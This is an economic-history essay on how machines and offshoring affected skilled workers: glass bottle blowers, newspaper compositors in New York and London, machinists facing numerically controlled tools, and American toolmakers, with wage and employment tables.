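The Flint Glass Workers' union controlled the factory where an early version of the machine was running. It resisted by insisting on piece rates that made a machine-made jar cost as much in wages as a hand-made one. The owner stopped making the jars and licensed the machine to non-union factories. The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association instead claimed the new jobs for its members, as the compositors had. By 1905 skilled machine operators were earning as much as hand blowers. Meanwhile, the number of hand blowers had grown from 6,000 to 9,000 because Americans were buying more bottles of every kind.

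A later machine needed no skill to run. Michael Owens had started work in a glass factory at ten and had been active in the glass workers' union, according to *Making Glass Bottles*. He and the engineer William Bock spent five years and more than $500,000 on an automatic bottle machine, the University of Toledo's *Owens the Innovator* reports. It sucked the right amount of glass out of the furnace and formed the bottle without help. The workers who tended it did not control its speed, and in 1906 they earned 20 cents an hour. The Owens company put the labour cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand.

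Eight Owens machines were in operation in 1905–06 and 200 in 1916–17, by which time each could produce as much as 54 hand blowers. Barnett's figures for the whole industry show what happened to the skilled men:

| Year | Bottles and jars (million gross) | Hand blowers | Semi-automatic operators | Blower's daily pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 12 | 9,000 | 1,000 | $7 |
| 1917 | 24 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $6 |
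| 1924 | 18 | 1,000 | 300 | $7 |

By 1924 the blowers' pay had returned to its starting level, but union wage rates in other American trades had more than doubled since 1907, so the blowers had lost over half of their pay relative to those trades. Most of the boys who assisted them were gone too, which few people regretted. According to Invention & Technology's *Owens AR Bottle Machine*, the National Child Labor Committee said in 1913 that the automatic machine had done more against child labour than the committee's own legislative efforts.

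### Wage cuts as a defence

The blowers' president, Denis Hayes, told employers in 1905 that no reduction in wages could stop the machine. His union had already tried cutting wages. In 1898 a leading maker of fruit jars had started one of his plants with non-union men, and the union cut its hand rate for the jars by 45 percent rather than lose control of his other plants. The manufacturer still installed machines the next year.

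The union gave way in 1909, when 3,000 blowers were out of work and manufacturers who still used hand labour threatened to abandon the national conference that set wages for the whole trade. It accepted a cut of 20 percent on beer bottles and similar ware, another 20 percent in 1912 on everything that machines were making, and further cuts on small bottles in 1914. By 1915 blowers earned less than two thirds of the 1908 rate for each beer bottle.

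The employers had asked for a 50 percent cut in rates, arguing that high wages for hand workers let an inventor run an imperfect machine at a profit while he improved it. They said the union should therefore cut its rates before the machine was ready, even on bottles that no machine could yet make. Allen's account of the power loom relies on the same mechanism. The argument fits the Owens machine badly because the saving was so large. Even if blowers had earned no more than labourers, hand labour would still have cost about four times as much as machine labour. This comparison leaves out the cost of the machine and the licence fee, which only the firms that used it knew, but Barnett found that the cuts had no appreciable effect on how many men lost their trade, though a few hand factories stayed open a little longer.

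The blowers also had trouble limiting their own numbers. Apprenticeship restricted entry and had supported their wages in good years, but it also gave employers cheap labour. An apprentice received half the journeyman's piece rate for five years, though after one year he made about as many bottles, so employers always wanted more apprentices. In 1907, when business was booming, employers secured one apprentice for every ten journeymen instead of one for every fifteen. The union obtained a complete stop on apprentices only in 1909 and 1912, when it also conceded large wage cuts. Barnett thought an earlier reform would have kept a thousand or more men from entering a dying craft.

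### Why the blowers could not follow the compositors

A trade can keep all its skilled workers employed only if its output grows as fast as output per worker. A Linotype operator did the work of four hand compositors. Each worker on the later Owens machines did the work of eighteen blowers, so the country would have had to use eighteen times as many bottles to keep every blower employed. Its bottle use only about doubled between 1905 and 1917. Cheaper bottles contributed little even to that increase, because a bottle is too small a part of the price of beer or medicine to affect sales much. Barnett attributes most of the growth to a new taste for goods packed in glass, which people considered more sanitary.

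More demand for bottles would not have helped the blowers much, because running the Owens machine did not require their skills. Employers had no reason to pay a blower $7 for work a labourer could do, and the union never seriously asked them to.

The size of the wage gap between blowers and labourers seems to have affected whether the union could keep jobs for its members when a later machine arrived. From about 1917 glassworks adopted "flow and feed" devices, which dropped measured lumps of glass into the forming machine. Like the Owens machine, these ran at their own speed, though they needed a little more attention. By then labourers earned about half as much as blowers, up from a quarter or a third, and the union won its members preference for the jobs at agreed rates of 50 to 66 cents an hour. About a third of the 2,000 men who had operated semi-automatic machines in 1917 found work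 on the new ones. These terms were poor compared with the compositors', but the union had won nothing similar on most Owens machines.

Barnett's other case was the stonecutters, who fought a planing machine that did the work of seven or eight men. In 1899 the Chicago union shut down every planer in the city for about a year. Perhaps half the country's stonecutters had lost their trade by 1915, yet the wages of those who remained rose nearly as fast as those of granite cutters, who did similar work. Stonecutting employers had little money tied up in equipment and also faced the other building unions, while owners of hand-blowing factories had large investments that high wages would have made worthless. Barnett concluded that unions could often defend the pay of members who kept their jobs but could do little to limit job losses. Three trades are a small sample, but they were among the best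 organised in the country, so weaker unions would presumably have achieved less.

### The compositors' second machine

The Linotype left decisions about spacing and word division to the person at the keyboard. After the Second World War, publishers began to adopt equipment that took those decisions away from the operator. With a teletypesetter, a typist elsewhere punched a paper tape that drove the Linotype. Phototypesetting, also called cold type, formed letters as images on film or photographic paper instead of in metal. Computers then took over breaking text into even lines. After that, a newspaper could use the keystrokes of anyone who could type, including the reporter who wrote the story.

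In New York, Local 6 of the Typographical Union, known as Big Six, was strong enough to delay all this for more than a decade. Joshua Freeman's *Working-Class New York* describes its control of newspaper composing rooms. Even the foremen belonged to the union, seniority decided who did which job, and a printer with a steady position could send a substitute whenever he liked. The union could effectively veto new equipment, while publishers in other cities brought it in and endured bitter strikes over it.

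New York's printers struck in December 1962, partly over automation, and the city's main newspapers stopped for 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of typesetting tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. Later in the decade, the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer. The union asked for half the wage savings, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine, as Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reported.

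Bertram Powers, the president of Big Six, saw that this position would not last. In September 1973 he disguised himself as an apprentice and went to a printing trade show to see the latest phototypesetting machine, according to an account quoted by History of Information. A salesman told him that it would make unionised printers irrelevant. The next spring the *Daily News* found that it could print two million papers a day without its printers, and it locked them out for eighteen days.

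Powers still secured a contract that guaranteed a job for life to every printer with a steady position and every full-time substitute at the *Daily News* and *The New York Times*. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 of them, 810 at the *Times*. In return, for eleven years the papers could automate as they pleased, ignore seniority when they assigned work, and leave posts empty when printers retired or quit. The papers also offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire, and gave each printer six months of paid leave. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41. The *Times* set its last issue by Linotype on 2 July 1978. Within a few years, composing rooms had become, in Freeman's words, "ghost towns".

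The publishers paid so much to printers they would soon not need because the *Times* could probably not yet have published through a long strike, and the veto was still delaying savings that would continue long after the last printer with a guaranteed job had retired. Buying out the veto was cheaper than waiting, and the printers sold it while it was still worth something.

### Wapping

London's newspaper compositors held out longer. They were among the best-paid manual workers in Britain, and their union, the National Graphical Association, insisted that only its members type text for setting. Where papers adopted computers, compositors retyped what journalists had already typed. The owners of *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* closed both papers for almost a year in 1978–79, in a dispute largely about new technology, and reopened them with the compositors still in control of the keyboards.

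Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, bought the two papers in 1981. It built a new printing plant at Wapping, in east London, and staffed it with the help of the electricians' union. When the print unions went on strike on 24 January 1986, the company dismissed more than 5,000 people and within days was producing its four national newspapers at Wapping. Journalists typed their articles straight into the computer system. New laws restricted sympathy strikes and picketing, and the company moved its papers by lorry instead of by rail, where union members might have stopped them. The strike ended in February 1987, and the dismissed workers received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

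Most of the workers dismissed by News International were not compositors. They worked in the press rooms, in dispatch and in offices, and many had jobs that no keyboard could replace, so technology alone does not explain why so many lost their jobs at once. The New York printers had made their bargain while at least one of their employers still depended on them. By January 1986, News International had a complete second workforce in place, so it had very little reason to pay for its existing workers' agreement.

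### Who gained from the union's control

As intended, the 1974 agreement kept the printers on the list employed and paid even though the work that had justified their wages had disappeared. Such guarantees could last a long time. Years later, two Detroit newspapers were still offering about 90 printers with job guarantees a lump sum of $70,000 each to retire early, according to CWA, the telephone workers' union that had absorbed the shrinking Typographical Union.

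Skill declined well before the jobs did. Wallace and Kalleberg (1982), in *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, studied American printing from 1931 to 1978 and found that skill levels had fallen, largely because firms had moved to methods that used more machinery and less labour. They trace the change to falling profit margins after the war, which pushed large printers towards computerised typesetting. One industry's history over 48 years cannot cleanly separate the effect of machinery from that of other changes at the time. Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich (1984), in *Accounting for Labor's Share*, found that union strength raised the share of the industry's income that went to workers between 1946 and 1978. Together, these results suggest that a growing part of the printers' pay was rent, meaning pay they owed to bargaining power rather than skill. In 1904 most employers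 would have chosen a printer for the keyboard even without union pressure, but by 1974 they were paying for the union's power to stop the paper from being printed.

Many compositors lost standing even though they kept their jobs and wages. Cynthia Cockburn interviewed London newspaper compositors for *Brothers* (1983) as they moved from Linotypes to phototypesetting. The Linotype had its own keyboard layout, and running it meant working with noise, heat and molten metal. Now the men sat at an ordinary typewriter keyboard, which they thought of as women's work, and they felt diminished by it. Cockburn argued that their idea of skill had always depended partly on keeping women out, through apprenticeship and the union.

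Compositors had defended their status in those terms for a century. *Neither Boy nor Man* (Pelletier, 2026) shows that late-nineteenth-century Canadian typesetters used stories, poems and jokes in their trade papers to associate the work with masculinity, intelligence and whiteness. The threats they saw to the trade included typesetting machines and female, Black, Indigenous and Chinese compositors.

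The printers' protection came partly at the expense of other newspaper workers. According to *The Long Goodbye* (Sherman, 2012), the strike of 1962–63 helped to close four newspapers. Reporters, clerks and press crews, who had no veto, lost their jobs as well. The journalists' union feared that the more powerful printers would take any work the new machines created. It struck the *Times* in 1965 to get its own veto, but *Time* magazine reported that it won only a promise that it would keep its claim to jobs connected with new machines.

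The largest group left out was people too young to be on the list in 1974. In a dissertation on the city's newspapers, Eve Hochwald found that computerised typesetting had replaced skilled manual jobs, traditionally held by men, with clerical jobs that employers treated as women's work and with professional and technical jobs open to both sexes. The agreement gave printers' sons no claim to any of these new jobs.

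## Machinists and numerically controlled machine tools

While New York's printers were holding off computerised typesetting, American factories were buying machine tools that could follow a coded program. In both trades, workers and employers fought over who would enter the instructions.

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal from a block until the part has the right shape, size and finish. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes how machinists steered the cutter with cranks, levers and handles, and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. Noble quotes an operator who explained that this was hard because a casting bends when it is clamped and springs back afterwards, so a flat cut comes out curved. The operator added that cutters wear down invisibly until a slot is half a thousandth of an inch too small.

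### From handles to programs

With numerical control, a program guided the cutter. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path along as many as five axes, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of small instructions. A tape carried the instructions to the machine in a numerical code, and motors moved the cutter as instructed.

The idea came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold it to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the first machine three years later. By 1959 the Air Force had spent at least $62 million on the technology. It also paid to install more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories and promoted a programming language, APT, that required large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Aircraft companies could pass these costs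 on to the government, but most small machine shops could not afford them.

Japanese manufacturers made numerical control cheap, according to *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022). American machines used sensors to check the cutting edge's position. In the late 1960s Japanese firms left the sensors out and assumed the tool had moved correctly, which was accurate enough for most industries, though not at first for aircraft. In the mid-1970s microprocessors replaced the specialised circuits, and engineers began to call the technology computer numerical control (CNC). By 1981 Japan had more than 60 percent of the world market for CNC lathes.

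### Who would write the programs?

In 1946–47, General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, found a simpler way to automate machine tools. With "record-playback", a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced identical parts. A small shop could have used this system without programmers or computers, and the skill would still have come from the machinist. But General Electric never really marketed it, and Gisholt's version was dropped after a maker of numerically controlled machines bought the company.

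Noble argues that managers and engineers preferred numerical control partly because they expected it to take control of production away from machinists. Machinists often held back their output to protect a good piece rate or make the work last, and managers could do little about this while machinists set the speed of the cut. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A General Electric engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that numerical control put management in charge of the process, and saw no reason management shouldn't be.

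Noble acknowledges that cost and precision also favoured numerical control. The Air Force wanted complicated parts that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could produce. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the jigs and templates that guided hand-operated tools, and the government was paying for it. Noble emphasised managerial control because other histories had left it out.

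His interviews are good evidence that managers wanted control, but they don't show that this decided the outcome. The Japanese machines count against the strongest version of his argument. Their makers designed for small firms, without US Air Force money, and still chose programmed control, although by then it had a head start of about fifteen years.

Noble expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production*. In December 1984 The New York Review of Books printed an objection from B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner wrote that small shops had adopted numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Larger batches justified a special machine, and smaller ones were still worth making by hand. He said he had never seen the change succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. He also claimed that small shops owned about 90 percent of the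 machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the machines, but he agreed with Kuttner that numerical control did not have to deskill anyone.

Managers got less control than they had hoped. Many employers first put unskilled operators on the new machines, then reversed the decision when programming errors and worn cutters spoiled parts. Noble found shops where every operator had turned the speed dial down to 70 or 80 percent of the programmed rate. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 percent. Others locked the dials, which also prevented operators from making necessary corrections.

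Operators of the same equipment could have very different jobs. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators of CNC machines were not allowed to edit programs. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had the same types of machine and a powerful union, operators edited them routinely. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), which used a national survey of American production managers, found that small plants belonging to small firms most often let blue-collar workers program the machines. Technology and product alone did not explain the choice.

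Separating programming from machining may have cost employers money. *Productivity and Information Technology* found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently where production workers did more of the programming. That may be because better-run plants trusted their workers more, but the result makes it harder to attribute separate programming offices to efficiency alone.

### The effect on jobs

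Boustan and colleagues wanted to compare industries that computerised early with industries that computerised late. Data on which American firms bought CNC machines are patchy, and firms that chose to buy them may have differed from others in many ways. The study therefore estimates how exposed each industry was from the kinds of tools it already used:

exposure of an industry in a given year = sum over tool types of (share of that tool in the industry's 1958 stock, by value) × (CNC share of world exports of that tool up to that year)

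Suppose lathes made up 60 percent of an industry's tools in 1958 and presses made up the other 40 percent. If half of the lathes exported so far were CNC, but only a tenth of the presses were, the industry's exposure would be 34 percent.

The 1958 shares come from a trade magazine's survey of 5,560 metalworking plants, and the export figures come from Japan, Germany and Italy. Leaving out American toolmakers reduces the risk that the measure reflects what American factories wanted to buy. Lathes were easier to automate than grinding machines, so CNC models made up half of Japan's lathe exports by 1976 but did not make up half of its grinding machine exports until around 1992. Aircraft makers, who relied on boring and milling machines, reached an exposure of 38 percent by 1990, a level that motor vehicle makers had not quite reached by 2000. In the three years the researchers could check,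 the measure correlated fairly closely (0.74) with the machines that industries had installed.

The table shows the estimated effect of a 10-point rise in exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990. It converts the logarithmic estimates in the June 2024 revision of the working paper into percentages. The education figures cover men only.

| Outcome in metal manufacturing, 1968–2007 | Estimated change |
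|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up 9% |
| Production jobs | down 11% |
| All jobs | down 6% (could be chance) |
| Men who had not finished high school | down 21% |
| Men with only a high school diploma | down 14% |
| Male college graduates | up 18% (weak evidence) |
| Non-union jobs | down 15% |
| Union jobs | no change (very imprecise) |

The fall in production jobs is the most secure of these results because it holds in every check in the paper. The growth in graduate jobs disappears when one industry, precision mechanisms, is left out. The comparison covers only seven industries, a small number even when followed for forty years.

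The estimate for total employment changed between drafts. In *Automation After the Assembly Line* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, more exposed industries gained jobs overall. NBER's *Labor Market Effects of Machine Tool Automation* put the gain at 25 percent for the same 10-point rise. The later revision finds no gain, but less educated workers lost jobs in both versions. The final version, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (2025), keeps the revision's main conclusions.

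About 45 percent of workers in metal manufacturing belonged to a union in the early 1970s, and Boustan and colleagues conclude that membership protected them from job losses. The researchers suspect that unions accepted the machines in return for job protection. When General Motors prepared to install CNC tools at its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees, much as New York's printers had done ten years earlier. But the estimate for union jobs is too imprecise to rule out a 15 percent loss, which is the estimate for non-union jobs.

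A 10-point rise in exposure also increased college enrolment among men without a bachelor's degree by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of about 5 percent.

The researchers compared 722 local labour markets between 1970 and 2000 to see where the lost jobs went. Where exposure rose by 3 points more, the share of the population working in metal manufacturing fell by 3.2 points more. Total manufacturing employment fell by only about 0.35 points, and overall employment did not fall, as other factories, shops and wholesalers took on more people. Computers could not yet handle wood and plastic well, partly because those materials are irregular and react differently to heat.

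According to the paper, CNC explains about two thirds of the average local decline in metalworking jobs, but this estimate looks unreliable. It is based on an average decline of 4.7 points, while the paper's own table gives 3.0. The figure close to 4.7 in that table is the average rise in exposure.

The local results also count jobs and don't follow individual people. A town could keep the same number of jobs if a 55-year-old machinist retired early and a 20-year-old woman started work at a plastics factory. Boustan and colleagues write that workers switched industries. Many probably did, but the figures would look the same if newcomers had taken most of the new jobs.

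### What happened to machinists' pay

The study does not estimate machinists' wages. It reports that a 10-point rise in exposure reduced the share of value added paid to employees by 1.6 points, from an average of 41 percent. Combined with the 9 percent rise in value added per worker, this implies average pay per employee rose by about 5 percent. That average includes engineers and managers, whose share of the workforce was probably growing, so it could have risen even if every machinist's pay fell.

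Other official figures don't easily fill the gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982) warned that federal programmes defined "machinist" differently, so a wage series and an employment series might cover different groups of workers.

Noble's smaller pieces of evidence suggest that pay depended on bargaining. A 1968 British study found that machinists kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where the machine used record-playback or a similar system. Some American employers put their best machinists on the new machines and paid them a premium, but kept the job's official grade low, presumably hoping to fill it more cheaply later. Strikes over pay rates for the machines were common in the 1960s, and one closed the Lynn plant for a month in 1965. None of this shows whether machinists as a group gained or lost relative to other workers.

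### Did the work need more skill or less?

Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, examined 57 machining jobs in American machinery manufacturing over thirty years. Average skill fell by 1 percent or did not change significantly, depending on how he measured it. He concluded that those who expected numerically controlled tools to deskill the trade and those who expected them to raise its skills were both wrong.

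Boustan and colleagues cite Keefe for a more dramatic finding, that shops replaced skilled machinists with unskilled machine tenders. Both descriptions could be true if shops replaced few machinists this way, or if other jobs became more demanding. But a change of 1 percent or less is hard to reconcile with a general replacement of skilled workers.

Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2007) found the opposite tendency in valve factories. Plants that bought computerised equipment needed operators with more technical and problem-solving skill. The equipment shortened setup times, which made switching products cheaper, and the plants moved towards customised orders. Operators who used to make long runs of a standard valve now had to deal with frequent changes.

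The studies disagree partly because Keefe averaged across many jobs, including skilled set-up work that the machines reduced, while Bartel and colleagues looked at operators, who may have started with less skill. Demand for customised valves may have mattered as much as the machines. In the factories that the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) visited for a 1984 report, running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one. So an operator could need new technical knowledge and still find the work duller.

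### Why the AI transition may be harder

In *When computers took over the factory floor*, McEwen (2025) reports that David Clingingsmith, discussing what the study implies for AI, named three conditions that had helped workers adapt: strong unions, a shock concentrated in a few industries, and other jobs to move to. He thinks all three may be missing this time, because AI could affect law, finance and customer service at once. He also cautioned that someone who loses a good job can remain worse off even after adapting.

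The study has stronger evidence for the role of alternative jobs than for the role of unions. Local employment held up because factories and shops that CNC had barely affected were hiring. A technology that spread through many kinds of office work at once would leave fewer such employers.

Slow adoption probably also helped. In October 1988, thirty-six years after the MIT demonstration, *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged* in the Los Angeles Times reported that only 11 percent of machine tools in American metalworking were computer-controlled and that more than half of the plants had none. A machinist who was forty when MIT showed its first machine could have retired without ever having to use one.

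## Toolmakers and pattern makers after offshoring and computer-aided machining

Toolmakers use many of the same machines as other machinists, but they make the equipment a factory needs before it can produce anything in quantity. A die is a metal form that cuts metal or presses it into shape, for example into a car door. A mould shapes molten plastic or metal. Fixtures hold a part still while a machine works on it, and jigs also guide the cutting tool. Manufacturers call this equipment tooling.

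Pattern makers do related work for foundries. To cast a part, foundry workers pack sand around a model of it, called a pattern, then take the pattern out and pour metal into the hollow. A wood pattern maker reads the drawings, works out the shape and the machine settings, and joins the pieces with glue, nails, dowels and screws, according to Irvine Valley College's *Patternmakers, Wood*. Metal shrinks as it cools, so the pattern has to be slightly larger than the part, and its sides have to taper so that it comes out of the sand without breaking the mould.

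A toolmaker starts with a drawing or a design file, checks the dimensions, cuts the parts, files and grinds them until they fit together, and tests the finished tool. The work sometimes has to be accurate to a ten-thousandth of an inch, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers*. An apprenticeship in Wisconsin lasts about five years, with 9,888 hours on the job and 512 hours of paid classes, according to the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Tool and Die Maker*.

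Toolmakers' pay reflected their training. In 1983, full-time American toolmakers earned a median of $433 a week, 40 percent more than the median for all full-time workers (Mellor 1985, *Weekly earnings in 1983*). They earned more than accountants ($408) and registered nurses ($402), and not much less than computer programmers ($472).

British toolmakers cared a great deal about earning more than production workers, but under piecework a fast production worker sometimes took home more than the toolmaker who had made his equipment. In 1941 Coventry's engineering employers agreed to pay toolroom workers at least the average earnings of skilled production workers in the district. The employers ended the agreement in 1971, and a few years later the government's incomes policy limited most workers to the same cash rise, which narrowed the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. In February 1977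 about 3,000 toolroom workers at British Leyland, the state-owned car maker, began a strike that lasted about a month. They wanted their old pay lead back and the right to bargain separately. Bargaining and government policy had reduced that lead at a time when few other people could do their work.

### Lost customers, imported tools and software

American tool shops faced three pressures around 2000. Many of their customers were moving production abroad, and those that stayed could buy their tooling from foreign shops. Design software and computer-controlled machines were also reducing the skill that toolmaking required, in the United States and everywhere else.

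The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Tools, Dies, and Industrial Molds* (2002) describes all of these changes. A committee of Congress had requested the study during a slump. The industry then had about 7,000 firms, more than 90 percent of them with fewer than 50 employees. The Commission sent questionnaires to 1,008 possible producers, and 325 firms that made tooling replied. They accounted for only about 9 percent of American shipments, and the 57 buyers who replied accounted for about 4 percent of purchases. Firms hurt by imports had more reason to answer, so the replies are better evidence of what worried the industry than of how much each change harmed it.

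By 2002 manufacturers were making more and more of America's air conditioners, vacuum cleaners, power tools, televisions and telephones in other countries, and they usually bought their tooling there too. A Michigan tool shop could hardly win this work back by trimming its prices. These losses also don't appear in figures for imported tooling, because the dies stay abroad and only the finished products enter the United States.

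Direct imports were growing too, but from a small base. Between 1997 and 2001, American imports of tooling rose by 191 percent from China and by 248 percent from Korea. Yet Canada and Japan, where wages were far higher than in China, supplied 74 percent of all imported tooling in 2001. The share of American purchases that was imported stayed fairly stable from 1997 to 2000, although it appeared to rise in 2001, based on the questionnaires. Around 2006, domestic firms still met 80 percent of American demand, according to the International Trade Administration.

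Buyers told the Commission that price was foreign toolmakers' only significant advantage. Some American sources complained that Canadian tooling could be 40 percent cheaper because the Canadian dollar was weak, but Canadian sources thought that prices were about equal and that the exchange rate lowered their costs by less than 10 percent.

An hour of a toolmaker's or tool designer's time cost one twelfth as much in China as in the United States, and one third as much in Taiwan, according to the Commission's news release, *U.S. Tools, Dies, and Industrial Molds Industry Faces Myriad Challenges* (2002). Labour was the largest single cost for American producers. If it made up 40 percent of the cost of an American die, a Chinese shop with the same hours and other costs would save 37 percent, or 33 percent if its workers took twice as long. To match the 37 percent saving through pay cuts alone,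 American toolmakers would have had to work for one twelfth of their wage. The glass bottle blowers had faced a similar problem with the Owens machine.

To compete in toolmaking, a country needed skilled toolmakers as well as cheap labour. Mexico had few of them and depended heavily on imported tooling. Chinese shops made good low-cost tools of low and medium precision, but the Commission thought they had difficulty with the most complex ones. American toolmakers' training still protected them in the hardest work.

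Software and computer-controlled machines weakened that protection. A designer draws the tool on a computer, and software turns the design into instructions for the cutter. Much of the accuracy that once came from a toolmaker's hands now comes from the file and the machine. The Commission concluded that these advances had raised productivity and reduced the need for highly skilled labour, the American industry's traditional strength. Because any shop could buy the equipment, productivity also rose in newly industrialising countries.

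Japanese companies invested in Taiwan in the 1960s and 1970s and trained toolmakers there. By 2002, Taiwanese shops had a reputation for quick delivery and competitive prices, while Japan's own toolmakers were struggling with excess capacity and cheaper Asian rivals. Hong Kong had lower costs than the United States, but much of its tooling industry still moved production to mainland China, where costs were lower still. Hong Kong had about 2,000 tooling firms in the mid-1990s and about 50 in 2002.

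One die can stamp a very large number of parts, so tooling orders depend mainly on how often manufacturers launch new products. Cheaper tooling therefore did not bring the large increase in orders that might have made higher productivity less harmful. Car makers bought almost half of American tooling, and they delayed new models in 2001 and 2002 to save money. Electronics and appliance companies were launching products more often, which should have created work, but they also wanted their tools sooner, which favoured Asian shops that ran 24 hours a day.

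### Closures and job losses after 1998

Bill Canis of the Congressional Research Service published *The Tool and Die Industry* in 2012. According to his summary, posted by the toolmaking firms' trade association NTMA, more than a third of American tool, die and mould shops had closed since 1998, twice the rate for manufacturers in general. Canis named the same causes as the Commission and added the collapse of American car production. Some foreign car makers that had opened factories in the United States also reportedly kept buying from toolmakers in their home countries.

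Ulintz (2015), in *A Brief History of the Tool and Die Industry*, gives the underlying numbers:

| | 1998 | 2005 | 2010 | Change, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in tool shops | 162,032 | 119,308 | 89,661 | down 45% |
| Jobs in all manufacturing | 17.6 million | 14.2 million | 11.5 million | down 35% |
| Tool shops | 9,057 | 7,192 | 5,789 | down 36% |
| All manufacturing plants | 412,453 | 365,351 | 342,844 | down 17% |

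Tool shops lost about 72,000 jobs. They would have lost about 56,000 if their employment had only fallen at the same rate as the rest of manufacturing, so the shrinking of American manufacturing may account for more than three quarters of the loss, and imported tooling and new technology for the rest. This calculation is rough because manufacturers cut many of their own jobs through automation, and a factory that employs fewer people can still need as many dies.

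The timing also suggests that Chinese tooling was not the main cause at first. Tool shops had lost a quarter of their jobs by 2005, when imports from all countries met only about a fifth of American demand. Imports continued to take work after that. The Center for Automotive Research's *Impact of Overseas Tooling Sourcing by Automakers* describes a significant decline over two decades in car makers' orders for new tools from American shops. Its researchers think buyers should count the full cost of foreign tooling, including hard-to-measure effects such as poor communication and complicated logistics.

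### What happened to toolmakers' pay

Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them, and publishes the results as *Occupational Employment and Wages*. The table uses the results for 2002, November 2004, May 2008, May 2011 and May 2020, and the Bureau's guide for 2025. The last column adjusts for inflation using the annual price changes implied by the Bureau's series on real weekly earnings.

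| Year | Toolmakers employed | Median hourly pay | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 105,210 | $20.54 | $36.80 |
| 2004 | 99,420 | $20.84 | $35.50 |
| 2008 | 85,610 | $22.32 | $33.30 |
| 2011 | 70,320 | $22.43 | $32.10 |
| 2020 | 61,190 | $26.33 | $32.70 |
| 2025 | 56,700 | $30.79 | $30.80 |

Employment fell by 46 percent in these years. A toolmaker's hourly pay rose in dollars from each survey to the next, but after inflation it fell by 16 percent.

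Toolmakers' pay also fell relative to other workers' pay. The *November 2004 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* put the median wage across all occupations at $13.98 an hour, and toolmakers earned 49 percent more than that. By May 2025 the median was about $24.50 and toolmakers earned 26 percent more. Their premium shrank by nearly half in about twenty years, mostly because their own real pay fell. The typical worker's real pay rose by only about 3 percent.

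The best-paid toolmakers lost the most. In 2004 the top tenth earned at least $31.37 an hour, or about $53.50 in 2025 dollars. By 2025 that threshold had fallen 17 percent, to about $44.60. The equivalent threshold for the bottom tenth fell 9 percent. Braverman describes a small group whose knowledge gains value, but these figures show no sign of it. But some toolmakers may have become engineers or full-time programmers of computer-controlled machines, whom the Bureau counts under other occupations.

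The best source for earlier years is a household survey that records the weekly pay of full-time workers. The 1983 figures come from Mellor, and the later ones come from the Bureau's 2002 data and its *Employed full time* series for toolmakers and for all workers.

| Year | Toolmakers, per week | All full-time workers | Toolmakers' premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $433 | $309 | 40% |
| 2002 | $762 | $608 | 25% |
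| 2012–14, average | $978 | $778 | 26% |
| 2017 and 2019, average | $980 | $889 | 10% |

The single-year figures vary widely because the survey reaches few toolmakers. Their premium was 35 percent in 2000, for example, 20 percent in 2004 and 4 percent in 2019. The Bureau has published no pay figure since then, and in every later year its survey has found fewer than 50,000 full-time toolmakers. The premiums are smaller than in the employer survey, mainly because that survey's median for all workers includes part-timers, many of them poorly paid.

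Between 1983 and 2002, toolmakers' real weekly pay fell by about 2 percent, while the typical full-time worker's rose by 9 percent. So toolmakers' relative pay began to fall well before China was an important supplier of tooling. Part of this early relative decline occurred because women's pay was catching up with men's. Full-time women earned two thirds as much as men in 1983, and their gains raised the median for all workers but had little effect on the median for toolmakers, nearly all of whom were men.

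The same survey provides some of the missing evidence on ordinary machinists. They earned 25 percent more than the typical full-time worker in 1983 and 6 percent more in 2002, so their premium shrank even faster than toolmakers' while computer-controlled machines were spreading. The survey can't show how much of the decline the machines caused.

Payroll records also suggest that toolmakers' pay fell relative to the rest of manufacturing. Dividing payroll by jobs in Ulintz's figures gives an average of about $42,600 per employee in tool shops in 1998, roughly 10 percent more than in manufacturing as a whole. By 2010 the average was about $52,400, 9 percent less than in manufacturing as a whole. These averages include managers and office staff, and the manufacturing average rose partly because low-paid work, such as sewing clothes, had left the country.

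The two surveys differ more on the number of jobs than on pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey shows 120,000 full-time toolmakers in 2000 and 27,000 in 2025, less than half the number that employers reported. Some workers whose employers count them as toolmakers may call themselves machinists. The trade has lost between half and three quarters of its members since 2000.

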